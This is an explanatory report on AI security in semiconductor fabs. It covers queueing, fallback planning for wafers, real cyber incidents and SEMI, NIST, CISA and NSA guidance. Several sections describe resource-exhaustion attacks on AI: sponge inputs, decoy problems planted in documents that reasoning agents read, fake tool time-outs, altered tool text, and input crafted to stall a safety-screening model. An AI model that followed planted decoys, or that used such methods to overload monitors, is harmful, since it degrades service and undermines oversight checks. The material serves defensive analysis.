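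A simple queue shows why trouble can start suddenly. Suppose requests reach one server at random, computing times also vary at random, and the server can answer μ requests a second on average. If λ requests arrive each second, the mean time from arrival to answer is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With a capacity of 50 requests per second and 40 arriving, the average response takes 1/(50 − 40), or 0.1 seconds. With 49 arriving, it takes 1 second, so 22.5% more traffic makes the average response ten times slower.

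If crafted inputs double the computing time, capacity falls to 25 requests a second. With 40 still arriving, the backlog grows by 15 every second. After ten minutes, 9,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes. If the attack stops then, the server still needs half an hour to catch up, because it must work through the slow requests while new ones arrive.

The attacker needs to slow only some of the requests. If a quarter of them take twice as long, capacity falls to 40 and the server has no margin left. If each crafted request takes 46 times as long, about one request in 180 has the same effect.

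Production needs little of this capacity. A fab with 1,000 chambers, each finishing a wafer every 100 seconds, needs ten thickness predictions a second. Engineers and agents would create most of the remaining load, and their demand is harder to predict.

### Inputs that need long computation

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described what they believed was the first attack of this kind on machine-learning models. They searched for inputs of normal length that used as much energy and time as possible. Odd spelling makes a language model split a text into more tokens, which takes more computation. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, a version with one typo takes seven, and a string of 16 letters and slashes can take 16.

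The attack often increased the energy use and delay of language models about 30 times. The group also used a 50-character input to slow Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was much smaller. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that found an increase of at most about 3 per cent in the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results.

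This history is fairly reassuring for virtual metrology, because a conventional network with a fixed number of inputs does nearly the same calculations for every wafer. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, and an attacker can reduce that saving, but ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip them.

Networks whose amount of computation depends on the input are more exposed to overloading. Software that finds several objects in one image, such as several defects on a wafer, first proposes many possible locations and then removes duplicates. In one attack described in the survey, crafted images raised the number of proposals from 101 to about 19,000. The whole calculation took 2.7 times as long, 41.4 milliseconds instead of 15.2. That delay would hardly matter for a wafer that waits minutes for its next step.

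*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that pair a small local model with a larger one on a shared server. The small model answers in 1.3 milliseconds when it is confident. Otherwise it sends the image to the server, where an answer takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attacker slightly alters images to make the small model unsure. This sent 99.9 per cent of the altered images to the server, compared with 46.3 per cent of the originals.

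The server could handle about 36.5 images a second. With total traffic held at a steady 50 images a second, replacing half of it with attackers' images raised demand on the server from 23 images a second to almost exactly its capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests became 10.46 times longer. Gu and colleagues stress that this multiplier applies to one set-up. With other arrival patterns, the delay became 2.26 to 12.8 times longer. A fab could have the same weakness if its inspection machines classified easy defects themselves and sent doubtful ones to a central server.

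#### Reasoning models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers also attacked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid decoy problems in documents that such a model would read while answering someone else's question. A decoy might be a Sudoku. Three early reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku, more than twice as many as for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

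The decoys increased reasoning 13-fold on one set of questions, 12-fold on another and 46-fold on a third, and the answers stayed correct. Planted files made coding agents use up to 17 times as many tokens. Most of the existing defences tested failed or made the model worse at its task. Newer models used up to 2.3 times more reasoning tokens than their predecessors.

In a fab, the decoy could sit in a maintenance log or a supplier's manual. If an agent normally took 10 seconds and its response time grew in proportion to its reasoning, a 46-fold increase in reasoning would make it take nearly eight minutes. An engineer would probably blame the server, because the answer would be slow but correct.

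An attacker who can send prompts directly to the model can attack it without a document. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts that made ten models produce an average of 17,000 to 19,000 tokens, more than six times as many as ordinary questions did.

#### When a slow model makes the result late

A large slowdown matters only if the answer then arrives too late to use. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, a result misses its deadline only if

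A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Here T is the normal time for the whole process, D is the deadline, f is the share of T that the model takes, and A is the factor by which the attack slows the model. Suppose a thickness prediction normally takes 5 seconds to get from the sensors to the run-to-run controller, and the model takes 1 of those seconds, so f is 0.2. If the next wafer starts in 100 seconds, the attack has to slow the model by a factor of more than 96 to make the prediction late. A 30-fold slowdown would deliver the prediction after 34 seconds, in time for the next recipe.

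The formula covers a single request with no queue. On a shared server, a much smaller slowdown can cause a backlog, which may delay users who did not receive the crafted input.

### Agents that do not stop

Agents can overload a server without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that keeps calling a language model for as long as the model requests another web search. Each round adds text that the model must process in the next, and nothing limits the number of rounds. Most agent software lets developers set a maximum, but they sometimes leave it out, set it too high or put it where it does not cover the loop.

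The team scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them, or under 1 per cent of the projects. The scan could not detect agents that make no progress because of their own poor decisions, so the real share is probably higher.

An attacker can also make an agent repeat the same call. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests an attack that intercepts an agent's call to a tool and returns a false time-out message with advice to try again. The tool never runs, so the call doesn't appear in its own records. Genuine time-outs would have much the same effect. If a fab's maintenance database slows down under load and twenty agents all retry, they add to that load.

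In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), the attacker changes only the text of a tool that the agent uses. The agent then makes a long series of unnecessary calls before it finishes its task correctly. The survey reports that this increases the cost per question by up to 658 times. A fab that pays an outside service by the token could reach its spending limit and lose access. Researchers call this "denial of wallet", and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

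Attackers can also overload safety checks. Some systems use one model to screen every agent's output for harmful instructions. The survey describes text written to keep this model reasoning for a long time, so a single document can delay all the agents that depend on it. A fab that used a language model to approve recipe changes would have the same weakness.

### What happens to the wafers

When an expected answer does not arrive, a fab can hold the lot, run it on the last approved recipe or measure more wafers.

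Holding the wafers is the safest choice for quality if they can wait. But unless another lot can run in the meantime, a chamber that takes 100 seconds per wafer loses 36 wafers of output for every hour of the hold.

The chamber can keep running on the last approved recipe, at a risk that depends on how fast the process changes. If film thickness drifts by 0.02 nanometres a wafer and the limits are 3 nanometres either side of the target, the chamber can run 150 wafers, or about four hours, before the film goes out of limits. A sudden shift of 4 nanometres would spoil the next wafer. Fabs already recognise that a recipe goes out of date. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) describes rules under which a machine that has gone too long without running a product family needs a qualification run before it can process that family again.

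Measuring more wafers replaces some of the lost predictions, but wafers also have to queue for the instruments. Suppose an instrument takes two minutes per wafer, so it handles 30 an hour. It can serve nearly seven chambers if it measures three wafers per lot, but only four if it measures five. By the same queue formula, a wafer spends an average of 10 minutes waiting and being measured when 24 wafers arrive per hour, and 60 minutes when 29 arrive.

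#### Steps with a time limit

Process engineers limit how long some wafers can wait between steps, because a freshly cleaned surface oxidises and collects contamination. INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs* gives the common example of a bake that must follow a clean within a set time. Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), some of them at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, say in *Production Scheduling with Queue-time Constraints* that these limits are especially common in diffusion (the furnace steps) and that breaking them leads to rework, scrap and longer production times.

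*Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models* (Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated fab that makes ten products, each needing 242 to 583 steps. Each product's route has 12 to 42 stretches with a queue time limit, and a lot that exceeds a limit will probably be scrap. An outage of a few hours would therefore catch some lots partway through one of these stretches. Holding them there could ruin them, so the fab would have to run them on the last approved recipe or accept the loss.

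Holding a lot does much less harm before a timed stretch begins than during it. May, Kiefer and Lanza (2024), in *Digital Twin Based Uncertainty Informed Time Constraint Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, tested holding lots beforehand, using a simulation based on several months of records from a real fab. It would have held 21 of the 31 lots that went on to break their limit, but also 681 lots that would have been fine. They consider the needless holds almost harmless, because the holds were short and another lot usually took the slot. A fab that loses its AI could immediately stop new lots from entering timed stretches and finish those already inside.

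The time limit is far shorter inside some machines. In a cluster tool, a robot moves wafers between several chambers. *ReflecSched* (2025), which uses a language model to plan such work, explains that the robot has to remove each wafer as soon as processing ends to avoid oxidation or contamination. If the model made each decision live on a shared server, a delay of seconds could damage wafers.

#### What production can do without

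No one seems to have published a test of how long a fab can run without each of its AI functions. The table is a judgement based on what each function does and what could replace it.

| Function | What can replace it | How long the fab could manage |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic and report-writing agents | Engineers reading the logs | Weeks, with slower repairs |
| Lot scheduling | Simple priority rules | Days, with lower output |
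| Virtual metrology | Physical measurements of sampled wafers | Hours to days, depending on spare instruments |
| Defect classification | People sorting the images | Hours, until images pile up |
| Fault detection | The machine's own alarms and extra measurements | Hours on stable steps, much less on critical ones |
| Run-to-run control | The last approved recipe | Until the machine drifts too far |
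| Live scheduling of a robot inside a machine | Nothing quick enough | Seconds |

An AI scheduler is relatively easy to replace because, as May and colleagues note, fabs still rely mostly on simple priority rules to choose the next lot. Run-to-run control is usually ordinary arithmetic that can run on a small local computer, so an overloaded AI server should stop it only if the fab runs both on the same machine.

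Production depends far more on conventional software than on AI. A fab cannot run for long without the controllers inside its machines or the factory system that tracks each lot and specifies which recipe the machines load.

### Real stoppages

The best-documented stoppage at a chipmaker began on the evening of 3 August 2018, when a computer virus spread through systems and machines at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) said a mistake was made while installing software on a new machine, and the virus spread when staff connected that machine to the company's network. By 2 p.m. on 5 August, about 80 per cent of the affected machines were working again, and TSMC expected the rest to recover the next day.

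TSMC first estimated that the shutdown would cost about 3 per cent of the quarter's revenue and one percentage point of gross margin. In October, it put the effect at about 2 per cent of revenue and 1 per cent of margin, and said it had made up about 75 per cent of the affected shipments within the quarter. Revenue that quarter was $8.49 billion, so 2 per cent is about $170 million.

The TSMC incident shows how much a chipmaker can lose when its machines stop, and that a large one can recover most of its deliveries within weeks. It was not an attack on AI, and according to TSMC it was not a deliberate attack on the company either. Losing only an AI server should cost much less, since the machines could still run.

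Recent cases involve companies in related industries, not chip fabs themselves. In May 2026 a ransomware attack forced Foxconn, an electronics assembler, to temporarily shut several production lines at a server plant in Wisconsin, according to Kalinga TV's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack on North American facilities; Operations now resuming gradually*. The attackers claimed to have taken 8 terabytes of data. Foxconn again confirmed a cyberattack in December, but said it would have no material effect on operations or finances (Jones, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*).

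Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, found ransomware in its network in February 2026 and isolated the affected systems. *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) noted no mention of significant disruption at its plants. In October, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attackers had taken personal information.

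None of these companies described an attack on an AI model. Help Net Security also reports that the security company Dragos counted more than 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in a year, over two-thirds of them manufacturers. Since ransomware is already a proven way to stop a fab for money, attackers have little reason to learn how to overload a thickness model.

Malware could still cause an AI outage indirectly. A company that finds an intruder disconnects systems, as Advantest did, and a fab that cut its outside connections would lose any agent running in the cloud. The fab's own security team may therefore be the most likely cause of a sudden AI outage.

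### What each control can do

Quotas stop one account from taking all the capacity. They should count computing time or tokens rather than requests, because one crafted request can use as much computing as hundreds of ordinary ones. Attackers can get round individual quotas by using many accounts. Gu and colleagues tested a shared limit on all unauthenticated users of their image system under such an attack. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server turned away 52.1 per cent of legitimate unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent because the small local model had to answer instead. A fab can authenticate its own machines and staff, so it should need this shared limit only for outside partners.

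Priority queues protect production better. In the queue example, suppose ten of the 40 requests a second are thickness predictions for running wafers, and the server always takes those first. Even when the attack halves capacity to 25 requests a second, the average prediction takes only about 0.11 seconds, and the backlog consists of requests from engineers and agents. This assumes the server finishes its current request in a fraction of a second. If an agent's request can occupy the server for five minutes, a prediction may have to wait that long, so a fab should run its language models on separate hardware. An intruder who steals a production machine's credentials would also get its priority.

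Limits on computing time stop both the decoy problems and the endless loops. In their survey, Gu and colleagues favour hard limits over attempts to detect attacks, because a difficult legitimate question can use as much computing as a malicious one, and a limit works without distinguishing them. An agent needs one limit for its whole task, including retries and any helper agents. Otherwise, it can stay within the limit on each step and still run for hours. A task that reaches its limit may end without an answer. If an agent is cut off while diagnosing a rare fault, an engineer loses some time, but a cut-off virtual metrology model leaves the controller without a predicted measurement, so the software needs a rule for what to do next.

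Spare capacity protects well against breakdowns and modest attacks. If the server in the example could handle 100 requests a second, doubling the computing time per request would cut that to 50, and the average answer would still take 0.1 seconds. However, the fab would pay for hardware that normally sits more than half idle, and no reasonable amount of spare capacity would absorb a 46-fold increase in computing time for every request. A second server on the same network would also help little against malware like the kind that hit TSMC, which reached several fabs.

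Local hosting keeps the AI running when an outside service or the internet connection fails, and the fab doesn't have to share capacity with other customers. But a fab's own server has less capacity than a large cloud service and is easier to overload from inside the fab's network. Local hosting best suits small models, such as those for virtual metrology, because they are cheap to host beside the machines. A large language model that only advises engineers can stay in the cloud, because the fab can manage without it for weeks.

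A rehearsed fallback helps whatever the cause of failure, including causes nobody has thought of. The fab could test its fallback by switching off a model server for one shift on a stable product. The test may show that the controllers wait forever for an answer, or look for the last approved recipe on the server that is down. Each function also needs a time-out shorter than the shortest time limit on the wafers it affects. If a lot has to start its bake within four hours of cleaning, software that waits six hours before changing to the stored recipe will ruin the lot. Rehearsals reduce output somewhat, but they keep operators in practice at running the steps by hand.

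Attackers may also trigger the fallback on purpose. If they keep the predictions late, the fab will run the old recipe and a drifting chamber will go uncorrected. A fab can limit how many wafers it runs this way before an engineer has to measure one, and it can investigate repeated time-outs on the same machine as a possible attack.

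## What standards and guidance require of fabs and their suppliers

Existing security rules protect the computers and connections that a fab's AI depends on, but do little to ensure that a model's training data or live readings are sound. Newer guidance for AI does more, though it covers some of the four threats better than others. Almost none of it is law, so a fab that wants a supplier to follow a standard usually has to require it in the purchase contract.

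### The SEMI equipment standards

Four SEMI standards cover fab equipment security. One is a guide, which offers advice, and the other three are specifications, which set requirements.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| E169 (guide) | Security of the information systems in equipment |
| E187 (January 2022) | Minimum security for new machines: operating systems, networks, protection of each computer, monitoring |
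| E188 (February 2022) | Keeping malware out when suppliers install, upgrade, service or restore machines |
| E191 (October 2024) | Reports on the operating system of each computer that connects to the factory network |

A task force led by staff of TSMC and the Taiwanese research institute ITRI wrote E187, which SEMI calls a "common, minimum set" of requirements. Mynavi News' *半導体工場で求められるセキュリティ対策、重要なのはサプライチェーンとしての考え方* (2022) lists twelve, including written patching procedures, secure transfer protocols, malware scans, access rights and event logs.

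If an etching machine runs a fault detector on its own Windows computer and someone has poisoned the detector's training data, the machine could still meet all twelve requirements of E187. A malware scan would find nothing, because a model with bad parameters is not malware, and the account that installed it may have been authorized to do so. If the same detector ran on the fab's server or in the supplier's cloud, E187 would not apply to that computer, because the standard covers only the equipment's own computing devices.

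E187 also leaves out many sensors. SEMI (2022) limits the standard to devices running Windows or Linux and excludes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate parts such as valves and heaters. It also excludes devices connected to PLCs through sensor networks. A supplier could therefore deliver a machine with a hidden change in a sensor's electronics without violating E187.

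It is less clear how much of this gap E188 fills. Mynavi News, reporting on a TXOne Networks briefing, wrote that E188 covers PLCs but not Windows and Linux computers. That is hard to reconcile with SEMI's summary, which includes rules for replacing hard disks and computer components. Either way, E188 is about malware, so it should help prevent accidents like TSMC's 2018 virus outbreak, but a malware check would not stop a supplier's update from replacing a good model with a bad one.

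The first version of E191 has fields for the computer's identifier and its operating system's maker, name, version and build number, but none for an AI model. A fab could therefore receive every required report and not know that a supplier had changed the model.

SEMI describes its standards as "voluntary technical agreements", and in practice customers enforce them. SEMI's *Legacy Software Is Not an IT Issue* presents E187 as a set of requirements for buying equipment. According to *SEMI E187*, a page by the equipment software supplier Kontron AIS, only a complete machine can comply, and its manufacturer declares that it does. A fab that does not test the machine itself relies on that declaration. A large chipmaker can refuse to buy a machine that does not comply, but a small fab that needs one particular machine has much less leverage.

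The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it is law. From 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, as SEMI explained in June. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. This could cover an attack that used a flaw in a supplier's update software. It is less certain that a poisoned model would count as a vulnerability if the software around it had no flaw.

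### SECS/GEM: what machines tell the factory, and what they obey

Fab machines and factory computers communicate through SECS/GEM, a family of SEMI standards. E5 defines the messages, and E37 (HSMS) defines how they are sent over the network. A machine uses these messages to report whether it is idle, processing or in alarm, along with readings such as chamber temperature, pressure, gas flow and radio-frequency power. The factory computer can use them to send a recipe, start or stop the machine, or change its stored constants.

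The protocol does not authenticate these commands. PacketViper, which sells a filter for SECS/GEM traffic, says the protocol's designers assumed a trusted network, so a machine obeys any correctly formatted message, whoever sent it. PacketViper benefits from stressing this danger, but the SEMI task force on securing HSMS is evidence that the weakness is real. EDA, a separate SEMI interface for collecting data, has stronger protection. Its E132 standard requires a program to authenticate itself before communicating further, and lets the machine restrict which functions and data the program may use.

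PacketViper's filter sits in front of a machine and lets the fab choose which computers may send it a recipe, a start or stop command, or a new constant. It needs no change to the machine, so it is useful for old equipment. The company designed the filter to let traffic through if it fails, so that it never halts production. This is reasonable for a fab, but an attacker who crashed the filter would remove the protection.

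Authenticating HSMS would solve only part of the problem for AI. In the research system that Kaushik describes, machine data pass through a separate message broker and a database before the language model reads them. Secure HSMS would protect the data only as far as the broker, and an intruder could alter them after that. It also wouldn't stop a false maintenance note from misleading an agent. If the factory computer then sent the agent's harmful recipe, the machine would accept it because the command came from an authorised source.

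### NIST's draft profile and SEMI's shared questionnaire

NIST's cybersecurity profile for chipmaking, IR 8546, is still a draft. SEMI (2024), which helped develop it, expected NIST to publish it in mid-2025, but NIST (2026) announced a second public draft on 2 December 2026 and will take formal comments until 4 March 2027.

The first draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025) organises security work around five objectives: environmental safety, human safety, production goals, chip quality and the protection of sensitive information. Its writers included staff from Intel, Texas Instruments and the equipment makers ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The objectives apply to AI without special wording, because poisoned data and false readings threaten quality, overload threatens production, and model extraction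 threatens sensitive information.

But the objectives do not specify what to do about an AI model. NIST's project web page, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describes the profile as voluntary and non-regulatory, and each company chooses its own controls. The first draft marked which security outcomes were critical to each objective, though NIST suspected that its method had marked too many. The second draft drops those tables, which may make it easier for companies to accept but gives a fab less help in deciding what to do first.

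SEMI's Standardized Semiconductor Cyber Assessment (SSCA) may have more influence on suppliers. Suppliers now answer separate questionnaires from different customers, and the SSCA would replace these with one questionnaire, backed by evidence of their controls. It measures how mature a company's security is, which gives more detail than a pass or fail. In March 2026 researchers at Swansea University were still working out what evidence it should require, and held workshops in Nuremberg and Swansea to introduce it, according to Business News Wales. Neither that article nor SEMI's description mentions AI models. If SEMI added a question about them, it could reach many suppliers without a new standard.

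### Guidance written for AI

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners focus on machine learning, language models and agents, but operators may also apply them to older statistical methods. CISA wants operators to first consider whether an established method would work, since AI adds complexity and needs ongoing maintenance. It also expects language models to run mostly in business systems, using data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models to run closer to the machines. Intel's agents, which run in the company's IT cloud, broadly fit this pattern.

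CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, which would be difficult to apply literally in a fab. Where virtual metrology feeds run-to-run control, an engineer might have to approve 36 recipe changes an hour for each chamber. Because CISA's wording is "limit", a fab could reasonably let the controller make small changes and require approval only for large ones.

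The May 2025 guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, is much more specific about data. It asks organisations to:

- sign the original dataset and have each person who revises it sign the change;
- record changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions or edits, where feasible;
- stop a training run and audit the whole database if its certificate check fails;
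- seek formal certification from outside suppliers that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

The last item matters to a fab that adapts a downloaded image model to classify defects. Some public image datasets are only lists of web links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the images there. NSA cites research that found one such dataset could be effectively poisoned for as little as $60. A certificate would offer limited protection because it covers only known problems. A company that failed to notice someone like the dishonest layout designer in the hotspot experiments could still issue a truthful certificate.

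NSA's advice on telling an attack from drift could also mislead a fab. NSA says gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and sudden, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This may be a fair guide to ordinary intrusions, but the poisoning attacks on the water-treatment detector relied on gradual changes. A fab that followed the rule would mistake such an attack for drift and retrain the model on recent data, as NSA advises for drift, which would help the attacker.

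A third document, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, covers the widest range. It gives engineers and researchers shared names for the attacks and reviews the defences and their limits, but it sets no requirements.

### How the texts treat the four threats

| Threat | SEMI E187, E188 and E191 | CISA | NSA | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | No specific requirement; access rights and logs help | Covered; control who can view or change plant data | Covered in detail; signatures, provenance, certificates, anomaly checks | Covered |
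| Sensor-feed manipulation | No specific requirement; E187 excludes sensors connected through PLCs | Train staff to check AI output against other sensors | Covers misleading inputs in general; monitor inputs and outputs | Covers altered inputs |
| Model extraction | No specific requirement; access rights help | Warns that models can retain process data; keep sensitive data out of models hosted by others | Covers recovery of training data, but not copying of the model | Covers both |
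| Denial of service | No specific requirement; malware protection helps | Be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control | Not covered | Covered |

The guidance offers the most practical help on data poisoning. It covers false sensor readings less fully than the threat deserves, but CISA usefully suggests that staff learn how to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and what to do when the output is wrong. In a fab, this would mean training technicians to recognise when a controller is correcting for a fault that doesn't exist.

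The standards and guidance offer the least protection against someone copying a model through its answers. NSA recommends that an AI system's output generally receive the same security classification as its input, which would help, although NSA did not write the rule for this purpose. Under that rule, a thickness prediction calculated from confidential recipe settings would be as confidential as the recipe. This would block most of the ways a partner could copy the model, but it would also prevent a supplier from seeing predictions it needs to repair its own machine. A fab would have to allow exceptions, ideally for one machine and a limited time.

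For overload, the gap in the AI guidance matters less, because ordinary security rules already deal with malware and server failures.

#### Agents

Besides CISA's principles, the 2026 advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners deals with agents directly, and NIST has begun two relevant projects. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile that covers agents as well as predictive models. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome for AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. A fab could use those priorities to supplement the chipmaking profile, which no longer has its criticality tables.

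The other project concerns incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's main incident-response guide and to write guidance for incidents involving training data, models and autonomous agents. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind the plans warned that agents might fail faster than people could respond. NIST concluded in its workshop report that response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. This is strong evidence that existing rules are not enough, because NIST wrote many of them.

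### Who answers for a model that the supplier maintains?

Suppose an equipment maker trains a fault detector on data from several customers, installs it on an etching machine and retrains it remotely every month. After one update, the detector stops recognising a pressure fault, and the fab scraps 200 wafers before metrology reveals the problem.

E187 would not settle who is responsible. The manufacturer's declaration covers security measures such as patches and accounts, and all of those may have worked. CISA expects the fab to have agreed on responsibilities beforehand with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates or services the system. It recommends that the contract require the supplier to:

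- explain which features use AI, what software components they contain and where the models run;
- warn the fab if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action;
- follow a policy on how it stores, moves and uses the fab's data;
- let the fab switch AI features off under agreed conditions.

CISA also advises operators to ask whether the system can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. None of these terms covers who pays for the 200 wafers, so the contract has to specify that too.

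Chip industry sources differ on how to divide security work between fabs and their suppliers. Fahad Golra of Agileo Automation, writing for SEMI, sees responsibility moving towards equipment makers, who increasingly have to show that their machines remain secure throughout their working lives. Equipment makers in turn need evidence from their suppliers of robots, sensors and software. Golra wants those suppliers to be able to explain how they test a patch, restore the secure configuration after maintenance and keep the evidence. He was writing about conventional software, but the same questions apply to a monthly update of an AI model. SEMI reported that speakers from the research organisation NY CREATES put more of the responsibility on fabs at SEMICON West in 2025, urging them to oversee suppliers continuously.

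Both are partly right, because the fab cannot inspect training data that includes other customers' records, and the supplier cannot measure the fab's wafers. A sensible contract would make the supplier responsible for the data and require it to identify every model version and give notice of updates. The fab would test each new version on its reference wafers and keep the old one available. In the example, the supplier would bear the loss if it had changed the model without notice, and the fab would bear at least part of it if it had skipped the test.

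Data sharing complicates this division. CISA notes that operators may not want suppliers to train AI on their data, which can contain intellectual property. But a detector trained only on one fab's machines will have seen few examples of rare faults. A fab could compromise by sharing traces from confirmed faults and withholding those from normal production, which reveal more about its recipes.

### Do fabs need requirements specific to AI?

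The main argument against new requirements is that AI changes faster than standards do. NIST took 22 months to get from the first draft of its chipmaking profile to the second. A rule that prescribed a particular defence against poisoning could be out of date before suppliers adopted it, and might prevent them from using a better one. Golra similarly argues that security rules in general should specify the result and the evidence but leave the choice of tools to the supplier.

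New rules would also cost money. If a fab had 1,000 chambers with one model each, retrained every model monthly and an engineer spent an hour approving each update, approvals would take 1,000 hours a month, or the work of about six full-time engineers. Suppliers already spend time on overlapping standards, and the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance published an informal comparison of E187 with the broader ISA/IEC 62443 standards partly to help them avoid duplicating documents.

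Voluntary guidance can become a burden too. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, written for businesses, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A fab might then have to justify every departure from the profile, even where a recommendation made little sense for its equipment.

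Supporters of new requirements can reply that the existing ones check a machine's general security but not its AI model. A machine can have a supported operating system, strong authentication and clean malware scans while its fault detector misses one kind of fault. The supplier may also retrain the model many times after the machine passes. Leaving everything to contracts favours the largest chipmakers, which can demand test results and audits that smaller fabs may never get. The burden of approval also has to be weighed against the harm from a bad model, which may affect every machine that receives the same update.

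Requirements are easier to justify if they are few and concern results. A fab needs to know which model is running, who changed it, how it performed on data the supplier did not choose, and how to switch it off. This information would remain useful whatever kind of model came next. Software could also do much of the checking. If it tested every new version and sent only the 5 per cent with unusual results to an engineer, the 1,000 hours of approvals in the example would fall to 50.

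SEMI could start by adding the model's version and last training date to E191 reports. Fabs would then receive this information in the automatic messages that already include the operating system's version, and could hold a machine whose model had changed without notice.
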